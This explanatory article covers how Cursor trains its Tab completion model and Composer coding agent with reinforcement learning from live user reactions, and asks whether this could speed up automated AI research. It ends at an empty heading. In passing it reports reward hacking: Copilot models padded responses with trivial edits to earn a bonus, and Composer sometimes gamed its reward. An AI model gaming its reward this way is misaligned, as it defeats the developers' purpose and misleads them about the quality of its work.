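# Online reinforcement learning in coding assistants and the automation of AI research

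## Coding assistants, reinforcement learning and the question about AI research

A coding assistant is an AI tool that helps people write software. Current assistants run on large language models, which are programs that produce text, including code, one small piece at a time. Model developers usually train a model, release it, and leave it unchanged until a successor is ready some months later. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates some of its models more often. It records how users react to a model's output, adjusts the model based on those reactions, and releases the new version within hours. This is a form of online reinforcement learning. AI laboratories use coding assistants to build the next generation of AI models, which raises the question of whether what an assistant learns from its ordinary users speeds up AI research.

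### Completion models and coding agents

Completion models, the older kind of coding assistant, suggest the next edit while a programmer types. Cursor calls its completion model Tab, after the key that accepts a suggestion. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab makes a prediction whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and the editor shows it only if the model is confident enough. The user then presses Tab, or ignores the suggestion and keeps typing.

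A coding agent takes on a whole task. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company's agent model, Composer, does this. The user writes a request, and the model picks an action, normally a tool call to read or edit a file, run a command, or search the codebase or the web. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the call and returns the result. The model uses that result to pick its next action, and the cycle repeats until the model stops, usually after changing a set of files. One such run from request to finish is called a rollout.

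CursorBench is a set of test tasks that Cursor drew from its own engineers' work. In one task, an engineer complained that a job had succeeded on its second and third attempts but still ended with the error "failed after 3 attempts". The engineer pointed the agent to some lines of code and the production logs, and asked for a fix. The logs were full of unrelated warnings, and the request contained no hint of the cause, which was a bug in a build tool. The tool had translated one line of the program in a way that carried the error from a failed attempt into later, successful ones. Requests in CursorBench have a median length of 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code.

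Agents have been replacing code completion. The Latent Space podcast episode *Cursor's Third Era* reported that Cursor's users now use agents more than Tab, its code completion feature. In *Meet the new Cursor*, Truell and Asif write that within a year the company's own engineers went from editing files by hand to working with agents that write most of their code.

### How a language model learns to code

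A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training means changing them. Composer 2 is a convenient example because its developers have published the stages of its training.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens a little more probable. Cursor skipped this stage for Composer 2 by starting from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token.

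Cursor then continued the same prediction training on a chosen mix of data, mostly code. It first used stretches of about 32,000 tokens and then, more briefly, stretches of up to 256,000, since an agent's sessions can get very long. A short round of supervised fine-tuning followed, in which the model learned to reproduce worked examples of coding tasks. On a smaller model, Cursor's team tried three different amounts of the code training and then put each version through identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code received more reward.

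In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model has no example to copy. It acts, and something scores what it did. A few terms are needed here:

- The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The usual notation is π_θ(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s for a model with parameters θ. For a coding agent, s includes the user's request, everything the agent has done so far, and everything the tools have returned.
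- The *reward* is the number that training assigns to an action, or to a whole rollout. Composer 2's reward depends on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is and whether it follows good engineering practice, with smaller terms for things like to-do items that the agent created and never finished.
- A *checkpoint* is a saved version of the model from some point in training. Developers can test it, go back to it, or release it to users.

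The methods that matter for coding assistants are policy gradient methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, boils them down to one expression for the change in the parameters:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

The factor on the right is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more likely. Ψ is a single number for how well the action turned out. The update makes the action more likely when Ψ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The model can only find better actions if it varies its behaviour, which it does by drawing each action at random according to the policy's probabilities.

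In practice Ψ usually measures reward relative to some average. If an agent makes four attempts at a task, and two pass the tests (reward 1) while two fail (reward 0), the average is 0.5, so the passing attempts count as +0.5 and the failing ones as −0.5. If all four pass, only the smaller parts of the reward (length, style) distinguish them. Composer 2's training compares groups of attempts in roughly this way. It also applies the final reward to everything the model wrote during the attempt. A session that includes a mistake but ends well therefore reinforces the mistake too, at least a little, and it takes many sessions for this effect to average out.

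Learning from live users is possible because the update requires no formula for how a computer or a person will respond. The probability of a whole session is the product of the probabilities of the model's actions and the probabilities of the world's responses. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the response probabilities drop out of the gradient of the log-probability, as Lambert's derivation shows. The training system only needs to observe the responses and turn them into a reward.

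The expression is correct on average only if the actions come from the policy being updated. Such data is called *on-policy*. Each update changes the policy slightly, so the data collected before it is no longer on-policy. Developers can partly correct for this by weighting each old action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but the updates can become destructively large when that ratio is far from 1. Lambert describes a popular algorithm, PPO, that caps the ratio for this reason. The cleaner solution is to keep collecting fresh data.

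Most of the visible gain from the later training stages was on tasks that resemble the work of Cursor's own engineers, which is what the company was training for. On CursorBench, which uses such tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark of software repairs. Composer 2 scored 73.7, compared with 65.1 for Kimi in Cursor's harness and 73.0 for Kimi as reported by Moonshot.

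### Live users, stored sessions and simulated tasks

Most reinforcement learning for coding agents takes place without users. In simulated RL, developers construct tasks in advance, each with its own copy of a codebase and, usually, automatic tests to score the result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to make such tasks. An agent starts with a working codebase that has many tests and deletes a feature while keeping everything else running. The model being trained must then rebuild the feature, and the tests for that feature supply the reward. Nobody has to write the task by hand. Because no user is waiting for the code, developers can run these tasks in bulk and run new ones after every update, so generating fresh on-policy data takes only computing power.

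The account so far leaves out the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* points out that a computer can be simulated very closely, but a user is much harder to simulate. People give vague instructions, change their minds, and may reject code that passes every test. Cursor therefore trains on the reactions of actual users, a method it calls real-time RL. The company serves a checkpoint to its customers, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new checkpoint for regressions, and releases it. Cursor releases checkpoints quickly because it needs fresh on-policy data, and it can only find out how users react to a new model by giving it to them.

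(A point about words. In textbooks, "online" reinforcement learning covers any training in which the current model keeps generating new data, and simulated RL often qualifies. Here it refers only to learning from real users.)

Developers can also keep the records and train on them later. They show what users asked for, what the assistant did and how the users responded. A recent example is Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the model's release in July 2026. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the training data included trillions of tokens of real interactions between developers and agents. Those sessions predate Grok 4.5, so some other model took the actions in them, and the data was not on-policy. However, stored sessions can be used to train a model of a different size, built a year later, perhaps by a different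 company. A user's reaction to a checkpoint is most useful for updating that same checkpoint, and soon loses its value.

Nothing stops a developer from combining these methods. Composer learned mainly from simulated tasks, and Cursor then added real-time RL on top.

### Where AI research comes in

Forecasters disagree about where AI's biggest effects will come from. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* emphasizes AI research, arguing that AI able to do this research unaided might find better software for AI, which would make it better at finding still better software, and so on, without new chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, add that this loop is currently weak because humans still do almost all of the thinking that improves AI. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from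 broad automation, not from R&D* argues instead that AI will matter most through ordinary work across the economy.

For most occupations, these two routes have little to do with each other. An assistant that gets better at reviewing leases does not get noticeably better at training language models. Software engineering is an exception because so much of AI research consists of it. Epoch AI has divided the research of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* lists the categories as choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Building code and datasets is software engineering. Researchers also run experiments and analyse results largely by writing code, and those at OpenAI use coding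 agents throughout the day. Few of Cursor's customers, however, ask an agent to choose a research direction.

What customers ask of coding assistants is also becoming more like AI research. When Cursor's team updated CursorBench to match developers' requests, it found that developers were delegating more long-running commands, data analysis and monitoring of experiments. An agent that monitors an experiment for a software company does very similar work to one that assists a researcher at an AI laboratory. In this one field, wide use across the economy might therefore supply the experience used to automate AI research.

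The argument that it does so has four steps. (1) Users' reactions to a coding assistant contain information that makes a model better at coding. (2) The improvement reaches the models that do AI research, either because they are the same models or because data or methods pass from one to the other. (3) Better coding speeds up that research. (4) Faster research produces better models soon enough to repeat the cycle, with users' reactions improving the new models in turn. The conclusion needs all four. A company with millions of users and no part in frontier research could satisfy the first step but not the second. The third could also be true on its own. Laboratories might speed up their research a great deal with agents that learned to code entirely from simulated tasks, in which case the users of coding tools would have contributed nothing.

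## How Cursor's completion model learns from accepted and rejected suggestions

On 12 September 2025, Cursor released a version of its completion model, Tab, trained on the reactions of live users, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Tab is a simple case of online reinforcement learning because the model takes one action and the user responds within seconds with something close to a yes or no.

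### Unwanted suggestions and the filter in front of the model

A suggestion takes up the user's attention even if they don't accept it, and most suggestions aren't accepted. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports an accept rate of about 30% for the completion tool of JetBrains, a maker of code editors, and 27.5% for GitHub Copilot in 2022.

A smarter model would only partly fix this. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code on the screen sometimes contains too little information for any model to predict what the user will do next. In those situations the model should suggest nothing.

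One remedy is a second, much smaller model that decides whether to show the user a suggestion. Copilot had one in 2022. Parth Thakkar, a programmer, found it by taking apart Copilot's editor extension and described it in *copilot internals*. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Its 11 inputs included the programming language, the length of the last line, the last character before the cursor, and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 0.15, the extension did not call the language model.

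In Copilot's score, an opening parenthesis just before the cursor had a weight of 0.932 and a closing one −0.999, presumably because a closing parenthesis often means that the code is already complete. In a logistic regression, a gap of that size multiplies the odds by about seven. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) also lists a weight of 0.997 for the user's previous accept-or-reject label. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) likewise found that a developer's recent record of accepting and rejecting suggestions was the strongest predictor of the next reaction. Nobody outside GitHub knows for certain what the Copilot score was trained to predict, but Jackson and colleagues guess that it was the chance of acceptance.

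Such a filter runs before the language model has produced anything, so its score cannot depend on the suggestion. It also uses very little information about the code. When de Moor and colleagues trained a classifier on usage data alone, such as the time since the last completion and the position in the file, it caught only 1.4% of the automatic suggestions that users went on to reject. Adding simple features of the text, as Copilot did, raised this to about 64%, and a small language model given the surrounding code reached 73%.

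Tab has a far richer internal representation of the code than any of these filters, so Cursor decided to change Tab itself to stop it from producing bad suggestions.

Cursor trains Tab with reinforcement learning, which can use rejected suggestions, the bulk of the data, as well as accepted ones. It could instead have trained Tab to imitate the suggestions that users accepted. But GitHub explains in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* that imitation can show a model what a good suggestion looks like, but cannot explicitly teach it what makes a suggestion bad.

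### A reward that sets a threshold

Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion whenever the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues give the following rewards as an illustration:

- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

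The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive exactly when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 0.25. Showing nothing always earns 0, so a policy that maximises reward will show suggestions above that threshold and withhold those below it.

The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The average reward for showing a suggestion is then (1 − t)p − t(1 − p) = p − t, where p is the probability that the user accepts it. Copilot's 15% cut-off would correspond to rewards of 0.85 and −0.15. Only the ratio between the two rewards affects the threshold, so 3 and −1 would set it at 25%, just as 0.75 and −0.25 do.

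A simpler reward of 1 for an acceptance and 0 for everything else would never penalize a suggestion, so the best policy would be to suggest something at every keystroke. Training directly on the accept rate would cause the opposite problem, because any suggestion that was less than certain to be accepted would lower the average, and the best policy would show almost nothing. The penalty for a rejection accounts for the harm of interrupting the user.

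This reward also affects what Tab suggests. If two edits are possible, the one users are more likely to accept has the higher expected reward. Unlike a filter, which can only remove a suggestion, this training can replace it with one that users are more likely to accept, though that may not be better code.

Why 25%, though? Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive the threshold from the programmer's time. A programmer who sees a suggestion spends some time checking it. If they accept it, they may still need to edit it, and if they reject it, they write the code themselves. Comparing this with writing the code unaided gives a break-even chance of acceptance:

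t = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

For example, a suggestion that takes two seconds to check and saves eight seconds of work when accepted is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above 25% and the user did not have to wait for it. The right threshold would therefore be lower for a long edit that is easy to check and higher for a trivial one. Mozannar and colleagues could not calculate the threshold for each suggestion because their best model of checking time was barely better than guessing the median.

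Unlike the illustration, Cursor's real reward accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility that Tab will jump elsewhere in the code and make more suggestions there. Jackson and colleagues do not give the formula, but earlier work on ordinary text shows one way to include size. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) sets the reward at (1 − α)L − β for an accepted suggestion of L characters, −αL − β for an ignored one, and 0 for showing nothing. Here α is the time to read a character and β the time to move the eyes, both as fractions of the time to write a character. When β is zero, this is Cursor's illustrative reward with threshold α, multiplied by the length. When β is included, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive if its probability of acceptance, p, is greater than α + β/L, so longer suggestions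 need a lower chance of acceptance.

Chitnis and colleagues then measured the actual delays by having nine people type 42 sentences each, with and without suggestions. A wrong suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 50 milliseconds and a right one by about 9, regardless of length. With delays this short, the best threshold for typing speed was zero, meaning that the system should always show a suggestion. But people dislike constant suggestions, so they must care about more than typing speed. Code takes longer to check than a single word, so these figures do not carry over to Cursor, but they do suggest that setting the threshold is partly a judgement about what users will tolerate.

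Extra terms in a reward can also backfire. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft's developers, while training a new completion model for Copilot, added a small bonus for responses that made several related edits at once. The models learned to pad their responses with meaningless edits, such as trivial comments, so the developers dropped the bonus. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

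### The policy gradient theorem and a single update

Training adjusts Tab's weights to raise the average reward, without requiring Tab to calculate p and compare it with 0.25. Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab develops some internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, or at least of whether it exceeds the threshold, but they leave that to the training process.

The direction comes from the policy gradient theorem. For a model that takes one action and gets one reward, it reads:

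∇_θ J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) ]

- θ stands for Tab's weights, and J(θ) for the average reward that Tab earns with those weights. ∇_θ J(θ) is the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward rises fastest.
- s is the situation, meaning the state of the user's code when Tab runs.
- a is the action, which is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. π_θ(a | s) is the probability that Tab takes it.
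- R(s, a) is the reward, which Cursor gets by checking whether the user accepted.
- ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) is, as before, the direction that makes the action more likely.
- E means the average over the situations that users are actually in and the actions that Tab, with its current weights, actually takes.

In a given situation s, the average reward is the sum over all possible actions a of π_θ(a | s) · R(s, a), the probability of each action times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is the sum of R(s, a) · ∇_θ π_θ(a | s). Since ∇_θ π_θ(a | s) equals π_θ(a | s) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s), the gradient is the average of R(s, a) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) over the actions the model takes. Cursor can estimate this average by observing the model's actions and the rewards they receive.

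In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved a more general version in which each action affects later situations. Strictly speaking, Tab's suggestions do this too, since accepting one changes the file. The general version replaces R with the total reward that follows the action. The one-step version ignores later consequences unless the reward explicitly counts them.

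Chitnis and colleagues give the example of a user who has typed "th" and wants either "this" or "they". A short-sighted policy may guess, while a far-sighted one waits for the next letter. In a test with 500 common words, the two policies disagreed in at most about 2% of situations, so at least in that toy setting, a model loses little by treating each suggestion as a separate decision.

A small example shows what one update does. Suppose that a policy has only one adjustable number, a "show" score z, and that it shows its suggestion with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0 it shows the suggestion half the time. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is then +0.5 for showing and −0.5 for staying silent. Multiplying by the reward gives the contribution of each outcome:

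| Outcome | Contribution to the gradient | How often, if p = 10% | How often, if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown and accepted | 0.75 × 0.5 = +0.375 | 5% | 20% |
| Shown and rejected | −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125 | 45% | 30% |
| Nothing shown | 0 × −0.5 = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Average | | −0.0375 | +0.0375 |

If a suggestion has a 10% chance of acceptance, showing it has an average reward of −0.15 and the gradient is −0.0375, so the update lowers the score z and the policy shows the suggestion slightly less often. At a 40% chance, the average reward is +0.15 and the gradient is +0.0375. If the update adds the gradient to z, the probability of showing the suggestion moves from 50% to about 49.1% at a 10% chance of acceptance and to about 50.9% at 40%.

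Individual observations are much noisier than the averages. When p is 10%, one showing in ten still ends in an acceptance, which pushes the score up three times as hard as a rejection pushes it down. Estimating the gradient with a standard error of a tenth of its size takes about 900 observations when p is 10%, and about 385,000 when p is 26%, just above the threshold. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies this noise as a major drawback of the basic method. Measuring reward relative to an average, as Composer 2's training does, reduces the noise without changing the average gradient.

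When Tab shows nothing, Cursor doesn't find out whether the user would have accepted the suggestion. For a policy that shows the suggestion with probability q, the average gradient is q(1 − q)(p − t), which is about 25 times weaker at q = 1% than at q = 50%. If Tab has wrongly learned to show nothing in certain situations, it will be slow to correct this because it so rarely shows a suggestion in them.

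(A real model has no separate score for each situation. All situations share the same weights, so what Tab learns from one user's Python file also changes its behaviour in similar files elsewhere. This is why the method can work at all, given that almost no situation ever occurs twice.)

### Why Tab needs fresh data every two hours

The theorem requires on-policy data, and each update turns the reactions that Cursor has already collected into data about the previous model.

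Reweighting the old data works poorly when the new model's suggestions differ greatly from the old model's. Suppose the old model made a certain suggestion 2% of the time and the new one makes it 40% of the time. Each old observation of that suggestion must then count 20 times, so a few chance acceptances can greatly change the update. Capping the weights, as PPO does, limits this effect but introduces some bias, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains. Reweighting also cannot recover users' reactions to a suggestion that the old model never made.

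Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather the data for the next training step, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million per step if traffic is even. Many of those requests lead to no suggestion, and Cursor may not train on all of them, but that still leaves plenty of data to average out noise.

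Time is the scarcer resource for Cursor. In the first phase of training its new Copilot model, Microsoft used 512 responses for every update, with 8 attempts at each of 64 tasks. It needed no users for this and could run one update after another. Its developers tested a checkpoint every 100 steps, which would take six to eight days at Cursor's pace. Cursor's slower cycle does provide reactions from real users, and Jackson and colleagues still see room to make the cycle much faster.

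### What the new model changed

The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate is 28% higher. The 28% could be a rise in percentage points or a relative increase, to 1.28 times the previous rate. Cursor's chart shows "percentage improvement", which suggests a relative increase.

On that reading, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed: 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25 of them. In the same situations, the new model makes 79 suggestions, and users accept 32% of those:

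| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 25 | about 25.3 |
| Rejected | 75 | about 53.7 |

The starting rate of 25% is made up because Cursor did not publish the real one, but the 1% rise in acceptances does not depend on it. Users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss or ignore far fewer. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from withholding suggestions that users would not have accepted. This helps users concentrate, but it is weaker evidence that Tab got better at writing code.

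The totals do not rule out some improvement in the content of the suggestions. The new model may have withheld some suggestions that users would have accepted and offset that loss with better suggestions elsewhere. To separate the two effects, Cursor would have to compare what both models suggest in identical situations, and it has published no such comparison.

Would a separate filter have done just as well? The evidence is mixed. Mozannar and colleagues trained one on the accept and reject decisions of 535 programmers using Copilot. Applied to past data, it could hide 25% of the suggestions, 95% of which the programmers had rejected. Starting from 100 suggestions and the 27.5% accept rate reported for Copilot in 2022, that would leave 75 suggestions with about 26 acceptances, a rate of 35%. This is a relative rise of about 27%, nearly the same as Cursor's. (The paper reports a rise of 7.2%,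 which fits this arithmetic if it means percentage points.)

That filter was tested only on stored data. De Moor and colleagues tried four filters with 34 developers for two weeks, and the results were much less encouraging. The accept rate was 1.42% with no filter and only 1.44% with the best one. A filter modelled on Copilot's had looked useful on stored data, but it lowered the rate to 0.62%. The plug-in used small, fairly weak models and its accept rates were far below those of commercial tools, so these results may be weak evidence about a filter for Tab. They are still a good reason to train and test on live reactions where possible.

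In simulation, Chitnis and colleagues found no clear advantage for reinforcement learning over a fixed confidence threshold. Their best learned policy scored 9.37 and the threshold 9.27, a difference within the margin of error. Their simulated user accepted every correct suggestion and never made a typing error. The language model's confidence already predicts most of such a user's reactions, so there is little left to learn from them. Real programmers reject correct code when they are busy with something else or want to write it differently. If online reinforcement learning has an advantage over a simple threshold, it probably comes from learning about behaviour like this. Cursor has not published a test of Tab against a filter trained on the same data, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

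### Attempts outside Cursor

Microsoft's new Copilot model has the same aim as Tab and uses almost the same mathematics, but its rewards come from a grader, another language model that passes or fails each response. "No edit" is a valid response, and was the desired one in about a fifth of the training examples in the first phase. Users' reactions affect the rewards indirectly, through the grader's instructions. The developers ran the grader on recorded situations, compared its verdicts with signals such as whether the user had accepted or dismissed a suggestion, and revised the instructions over 24 rounds. This avoids the two-hour wait for live data, but the model is trained on any mistakes the grader makes about what users want.

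The same project reduced unwanted suggestions without training the model, by changing the software around it. Copilot's editor software sometimes showed users a suggestion again after they had ignored it. When the developers stopped this, the number of suggestions each user dismissed fell by 22.4%.

Cursor has not released the code for its training system. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reconstruction by the team behind RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework. The team modified Continue, an open-source coding plug-in, to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user does something else or does nothing for ten seconds. One component receives these reports, another converts them into rewards, and a third updates the model and sends the new weights to the server that produces the suggestions.

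A live user sees one suggestion and reacts once, so RLinf could not compare several attempts at the same task. It instead used a simplified version of PPO that works from single reactions, even though this made the updates noisier.

RLinf did not have enough users to test this live, so it used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score completions from 0 to 10. After training on 3,000 Python examples, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.53 to 6.90 on 1,000 test examples. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.55 without this training. Part of the smaller model's gain may reflect DeepSeek-V3.1's scoring preferences, since its scores replaced user feedback throughout the experiment. Every example also had a gap that needed filling, so the training did not teach the model when to make no suggestion, which is where most of Tab's measured gain came from.

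## How the method was extended from completions to coding agents

Tab makes one suggestion, and the user accepts or ignores it within seconds. A coding agent may read a dozen files, run the tests three times and change several hundred lines before the user reacts. The reaction is also harder to interpret, because a user might keep most of the new code, rewrite one function and type "now the login page is broken". In March 2026, Cursor announced that it was training Composer, its coding agent, on reactions like these.

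### One reward for many actions

Suppose that two users each ask an agent to fix a failing login test. In session A, the agent opens the right file, tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then fixes the bug with a tool that does. The user is happy, so the session earns a reward of +1. In session B, the agent opens the right file but edits the wrong function. The user complains, and the session earns −1. If a session's reward applies to every action in it, training has these effects:

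| Action | Session A (+1) | Session B (−1) | Desired effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right file | more likely | less likely | more likely |
| Call a tool that doesn't exist | more likely | – | less likely |
| Fix the bug | more likely | – | more likely |
| Edit the wrong function | – | less likely | less likely |

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions were responsible for an outcome. The basic policy gradient makes no attempt at it. A session with T actions and reward R contributes

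R · [∇_θ log π_θ(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇_θ log π_θ(a_T | s_T)]

to the update, with the same R for every action. Training relies on averages instead. Over many sessions, opening the right file comes before success more often than before failure, so on balance it becomes more likely.

Detecting a mistake's effect by averaging over sessions takes far more data when the effect is small. Suppose that 70% of sessions normally end well. If a mistake lowers this to 20%, six sessions with the mistake and six without are enough to make the difference about twice its standard error. If the mistake lowers it only to 68%, the same precision relative to the difference takes about 4,300 sessions of each kind. An invalid tool call is usually a small mistake, since the agent sees the error message and tries something else. If one session in a hundred contains such a call, collecting 4,300 examples takes about 430,000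 sessions.

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a way to correct a single action. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the training system goes back to that turn and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability, say 1% instead of 30%. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, at that turn only. The reward for the whole session still applies. Cursor used this method in Composer 2.5's main training run, for coding style and communication as well as tool calls.

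Credit assignment also gets harder as sessions get longer. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can read about 200,000 tokens at once but can work for millions. When it runs out of room, it writes a summary and continues from that. The final reward also applies to the summaries. Summaries that lose an important fact tend to appear in sessions that fail, so training makes them less likely.

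### A new checkpoint every five hours

Jackson and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer's cycle, from collecting reactions to releasing a new checkpoint, takes about five hours. This allows four or five releases a day, compared with 12 to 16 for Tab. Software in the editor records what users do, and each cycle draws on billions of tokens from their sessions. The update adjusts all of the model's weights, and Cursor releases the result only if it finds no significant regressions in its tests, including CursorBench. The checkpoints go to people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Most of these users react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit.

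Cursor keeps the exact rewards secret. Cassano would say only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output. Jackson and colleagues add that part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes, and that Composer sometimes found ways to game it.

The batches have to be large because the rewards are so noisy, partly because of credit assignment and partly because a live user's request gets only one attempt. In simulated RL, a model might make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided much of Composer 2's training infrastructure. Training can then compare the attempts with each other, which separates the quality of each attempt from the difficulty of the task.

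Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. After many attempts at each task, training can subtract the task's own success rate from each result, so a success counts as +0.1 on an easy task and +0.9 on a hard one. With a single attempt per request and no other way to judge its difficulty, training can subtract only the overall average of 50%, so every success counts as +0.5 and every failure as −0.5. The updates still point in the right direction on average, but the mean square of these values rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so equally precise updates need nearly three times as many sessions.

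Cursor also wants all, or almost all, of each batch to come from the checkpoint it is updating. Suppose users would like Composer's replies to be a little shorter, and an update based on their reactions shortens them. If Cursor kept reusing the same sessions, further updates could make the replies too short, because the data would contain no reactions to replies that short. Jackson and colleagues cite this risk of overshooting as a reason to avoid old data.

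Cassano calls the live method "pretty inefficient" because the GPUs, the chips that do the training, sit idle for long periods while users generate the next batch of data. In simulated RL, Cursor accepts slightly stale data to keep the GPUs running. One group of machines constantly runs new attempts while another constantly updates the model, sometimes replacing the weights in the middle of an attempt. An update takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 20 to 60 updates fit into one five-hour live cycle.

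The live cycle will probably have to get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. Feedback will then arrive less often but should be clearer, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

### The A/B test of Composer 1.5

Cursor has published one set of results for real-time RL on its agent, from an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product at the same time. The test involved Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2:

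| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, margin of error or duration for the test. They also leave out the starting rates, the number of updates between the two versions, and any effect on benchmark scores.

The 3.13% relative fall in dissatisfied messages is probably not due to chance. If 10% of sessions originally led to such a message, the fall would bring this down to about 9.7%, and roughly 72,000 sessions with each version would make the difference twice its standard error. Cursor collects billions of tokens per cycle. If a session uses 100,000 tokens, each billion is 10,000 sessions, so Cursor could have gathered enough data within days.

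The lack of benchmark scores is a bigger problem. The test measured whether edits persisted and users complained less, which is presumably close to what the training rewarded. It therefore mostly confirms that the training achieved its immediate aim. Composer 1.5 may have become better at solving hard problems, at explaining itself, or at leaving alone code that users didn't want changed. The largest improvement was in speed, and faster replies alone could have reduced complaints. These changes benefit users, but they are weak evidence of greater programming ability, which would matter most for AI research.

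### What Composer learned from simulated tasks

By contrast, the gains from training without live users are large and show up on benchmarks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a close simulation of the real product. Each attempt at a task ran in its own virtual machine with a full development environment, including a web browser. Cursor maintained a separate copy of its production servers so that tools such as code search worked as they do for customers. One cluster could start more than 500 of these machines per second.

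During training, Cursor sometimes made tools reject imprecise requests that the real product would accept, or removed a tool, to encourage better behavior.

These are the scores of Kimi K2.5, the model Composer 2 started from, and three versions of Composer, all measured in Cursor's own harness. Terminal-Bench is a public test of command-line tasks.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
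|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench and 14.4 points higher on Terminal-Bench. The gain came from continued pretraining (mostly on code) followed by simulated RL. Cursor published no scores for the model between these two stages, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. In the experiment on a smaller model, better code prediction led to more reward later, which suggests that the pretraining mattered.

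Simulated RL also apparently enabled Composer 2 to solve problems that it would otherwise have failed even with several tries. During training, the model's average success rate rose, and so did the share of tasks it solved in at least one of several attempts. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a language model to settle on solutions it could already find occasionally, but in that case the second measure should have stayed about the same.

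Live users are not part of this account of Composer 2's training. Cursor also started Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, not from Composer 1.5, and later built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint, so neither model started with the weight changes that users' reactions had produced in Composer 1.5. Live feedback can therefore accumulate from one model to the next only in other ways, such as through stored data or what Cursor's developers learn from it.

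### What live users add

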